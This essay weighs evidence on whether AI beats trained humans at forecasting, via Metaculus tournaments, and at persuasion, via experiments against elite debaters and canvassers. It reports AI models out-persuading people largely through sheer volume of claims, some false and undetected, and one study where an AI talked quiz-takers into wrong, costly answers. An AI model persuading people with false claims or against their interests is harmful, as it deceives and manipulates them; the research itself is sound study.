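In the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros answered 99 questions that counted: 63 yes-or-no questions, 27 with numeric answers and 9 with several options. The topics ranged from elections and geopolitics to the number of cars Tesla would deliver. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. Metaculus then combined their forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

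The bot side was also a team. Metaculus ranked 173 bots on questions that the Pros didn't answer and combined the forecasts of the best ten. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. They answered in the last hour and a half before a question closed, which may have given them slightly more recent news.

Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen. Some of the Pros probably did too, which would make the human side a team of trained people with AI, although nobody gave all ten the same tools.

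The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes, it is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{Pros' probability}}\right).$$

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column of the table translates each average score into a single forecast. For example, the bots would score −20 if they gave the actual outcome a 57% chance when the Pros gave it 70%.

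*The bot team's results against the Metaculus Pros*

| Season | Average score per question | Bots' forecast if the Pros said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros' lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The 95% interval for the bots' score that season ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros may have been well ahead, but the bots can't have been ahead by much. Confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take more than 800 questions like these.

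*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest comparison. The Pros were ahead by 0.26 points, and if the two teams were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time. This is the closest result so far, but it is less precise than the spring result. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots could have been better by enough to matter without the tournament detecting it.

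Individual bots are still weaker than the best Pros. Nine of the top ten individuals in spring were Pros, as were six of the top ten in summer, including the top four. Combining the ten best bots seems to make up for this, but combining more doesn't help, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

The tournaments also provide evidence on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that heavy computation doesn't give AI the advantage in forecasting that it does in chess. In spring, Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that spent more effort on reasoning did better in all eight pairs. Against the other bots, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without it.

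Telling the Future also credits computation. Its author reports that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks people often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take them too long.

So computation clearly helps AI forecasters, but that doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because it has so far brought the bots level with the Pros and not past them. If trained people are near the limit, we would expect the bots to improve quickly, catch up and then stay level. The last two seasons fit that pattern, but they would also fit the bots being about to take the lead, and two seasons are too few to tell.

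### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had forecast the answers to questions due to resolve by September, such as whether a US state or EU country would restrict building data centres, how far a hantavirus outbreak would spread and what Brent crude would cost.

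The human competitors in the Cup were whoever entered, and they could use AI. Hindustan Times cautions that they are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. They competed as individuals for shares of a $5,000 prize, so the Cup is a weaker test of the prediction than the contest with the Pros, though it made a more striking headline.

A tournament win is also weaker evidence of skill than an average score. The winner among hundreds of people and bots is usually both good and lucky, and different questions might have produced a different winner. Three AIs in the top five is better evidence than one in first place. Telling the Future still describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict contests.

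The Cup's scoring may also favour bots. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest, which rewards revising a forecast as soon as the news changes, and a bot can check the news all night. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for small human weaknesses of this kind, so an advantage from constant updating would be weak evidence that AI understands events better.

Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hindustan Times also reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation that needs hundreds of forecasts may prefer the AI even if it is slightly less accurate, and the prediction doesn't cover advantages in price and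 speed.

### Where the forecasting half stands

AI has passed the individual amateurs who enter public tournaments. It has roughly caught up with the median of the 2024 superforecasters and with a current team of Pros, but it has not clearly beaten either. On this evidence, the forecasting half of the prediction still holds.

The claim holds by a much smaller margin than in 2025, when the Pros won by 20 points. The results also don't show whether it holds for geopolitics, because the headline margins combine questions about elections and wars with questions about car deliveries and temperatures. If AI were better at numerical questions and worse at geopolitical ones, an overall tie would hide a human lead on the questions Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. A tie could also hide an AI lead on those questions.

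Scott Alexander is more confident that AI has caught up. In July, he argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that we should expect large profits on prediction markets when AI overtakes people. In November, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the same blog, that AI now equals or beats the best human performance on traditional forecasting questions. AI does seem to equal the best humans on these questions, but as evidence that it beats them, he cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, which have the weaknesses described above.

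Alexander also discusses conditional forecasts, on which people are probably still ahead of AI. These estimate how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. Governments need such forecasts when they choose between policies. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters.

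Long-range forecasts are harder to assess. The Cup covers four months, and Riviere of Mantic thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasts that span years. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check this.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

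The effect of a conversation is the change in agreement compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers instructed versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to persuade by providing information.

The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the ten proposals, paid them to research the issues for about eight hours each, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

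*Effects on agreement with a policy, in percentage points*

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

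AI was more persuasive than every human group. No individual debater or layperson was reliably better than the AI, whose average effect was 13.9 points, compared with an estimated 9.9 for the best individual. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They gained about one point, which could be due to chance. In an analysis that estimates the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards.

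These people had no AI help during the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text. People in the coached group had learned from an AI but still had to write every message themselves. The experiments therefore test trained individuals working alone and without AI. A team of debaters with AI might do much better, and could at least fall back on sending the AI's own messages.

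### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also reduced the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

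Narayanan and Kapoor argued that persuasion, like forecasting, has a high irreducible error and that people are close to the limit. In this result, the AI moved opinion well beyond what the best human group achieved, so the limit is above the human level, at least in text conversations. But the result also complicates the opposing view, because the AI showed no special insight into people's minds, and at human speed it was no better than a good debater.

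The prediction also allows people "simple automated tools". A file of prepared paragraphs to paste from is a very simple tool, but participants in the experiments couldn't use one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where pasting is possible. Since speed was the AI's advantage, a well-organised team with a good file might have closed much of the gap without any AI.

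Another way to equip people against a persuasive AI is to help the person it is trying to persuade. Someone who could ask their own AI whether a claim was true might be much harder to persuade with 37 claims, some of them false. None of the four experiments gave participants such an assistant.

Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their single conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI still led by 1.5 points.

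### Whether a donation is against self-interest

The first three experiments changed people's opinions about policies, while the fourth tested whether people would give up money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

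The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is well established. When the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

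Donors ended up with less money, so in a narrow sense they acted against their self-interest. If that is what Narayanan and Kapoor meant, the AI outperformed trained people and the second half of their prediction has failed, at least for individuals who had to type without help.

But "against their own self-interest" is a strange way to describe giving to charity. People who donate 20 pence to help children usually want the children to be helped, and many would make the same choice after thinking it over. The money was also a small windfall. The phrase suggests acts that people would regret if they understood them, such as sending their savings to a fraudster or giving an attacker their password. An AI that is good at explaining what a charity achieves may be no better than a skilled con artist at getting people to do those things.

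Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to this in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People earned money for correct answers in a quiz, while a human or an AI tried to talk them into particular answers, some of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the human persuaders at getting people to choose wrong answers. This cost participants money they wanted to keep, although the sums were small and they didn't know they were losing it. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but were not trained professionals, so this isn't a test of the prediction either.

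AI has therefore been more effective than trained individuals working without AI at changing opinions in text conversations and raising small donations. Nobody has yet compared it with a team of trained persuaders with even simple tools, or with trained people at the kind of persuasion the prediction describes. A direct test might hire professional security testers, who trick employees into revealing passwords so that companies can find their weaknesses, and see whether an AI succeeds more often with the same employees. The companies would have to agree, and the testers should be allowed to work as a team and paste in prepared scripts.
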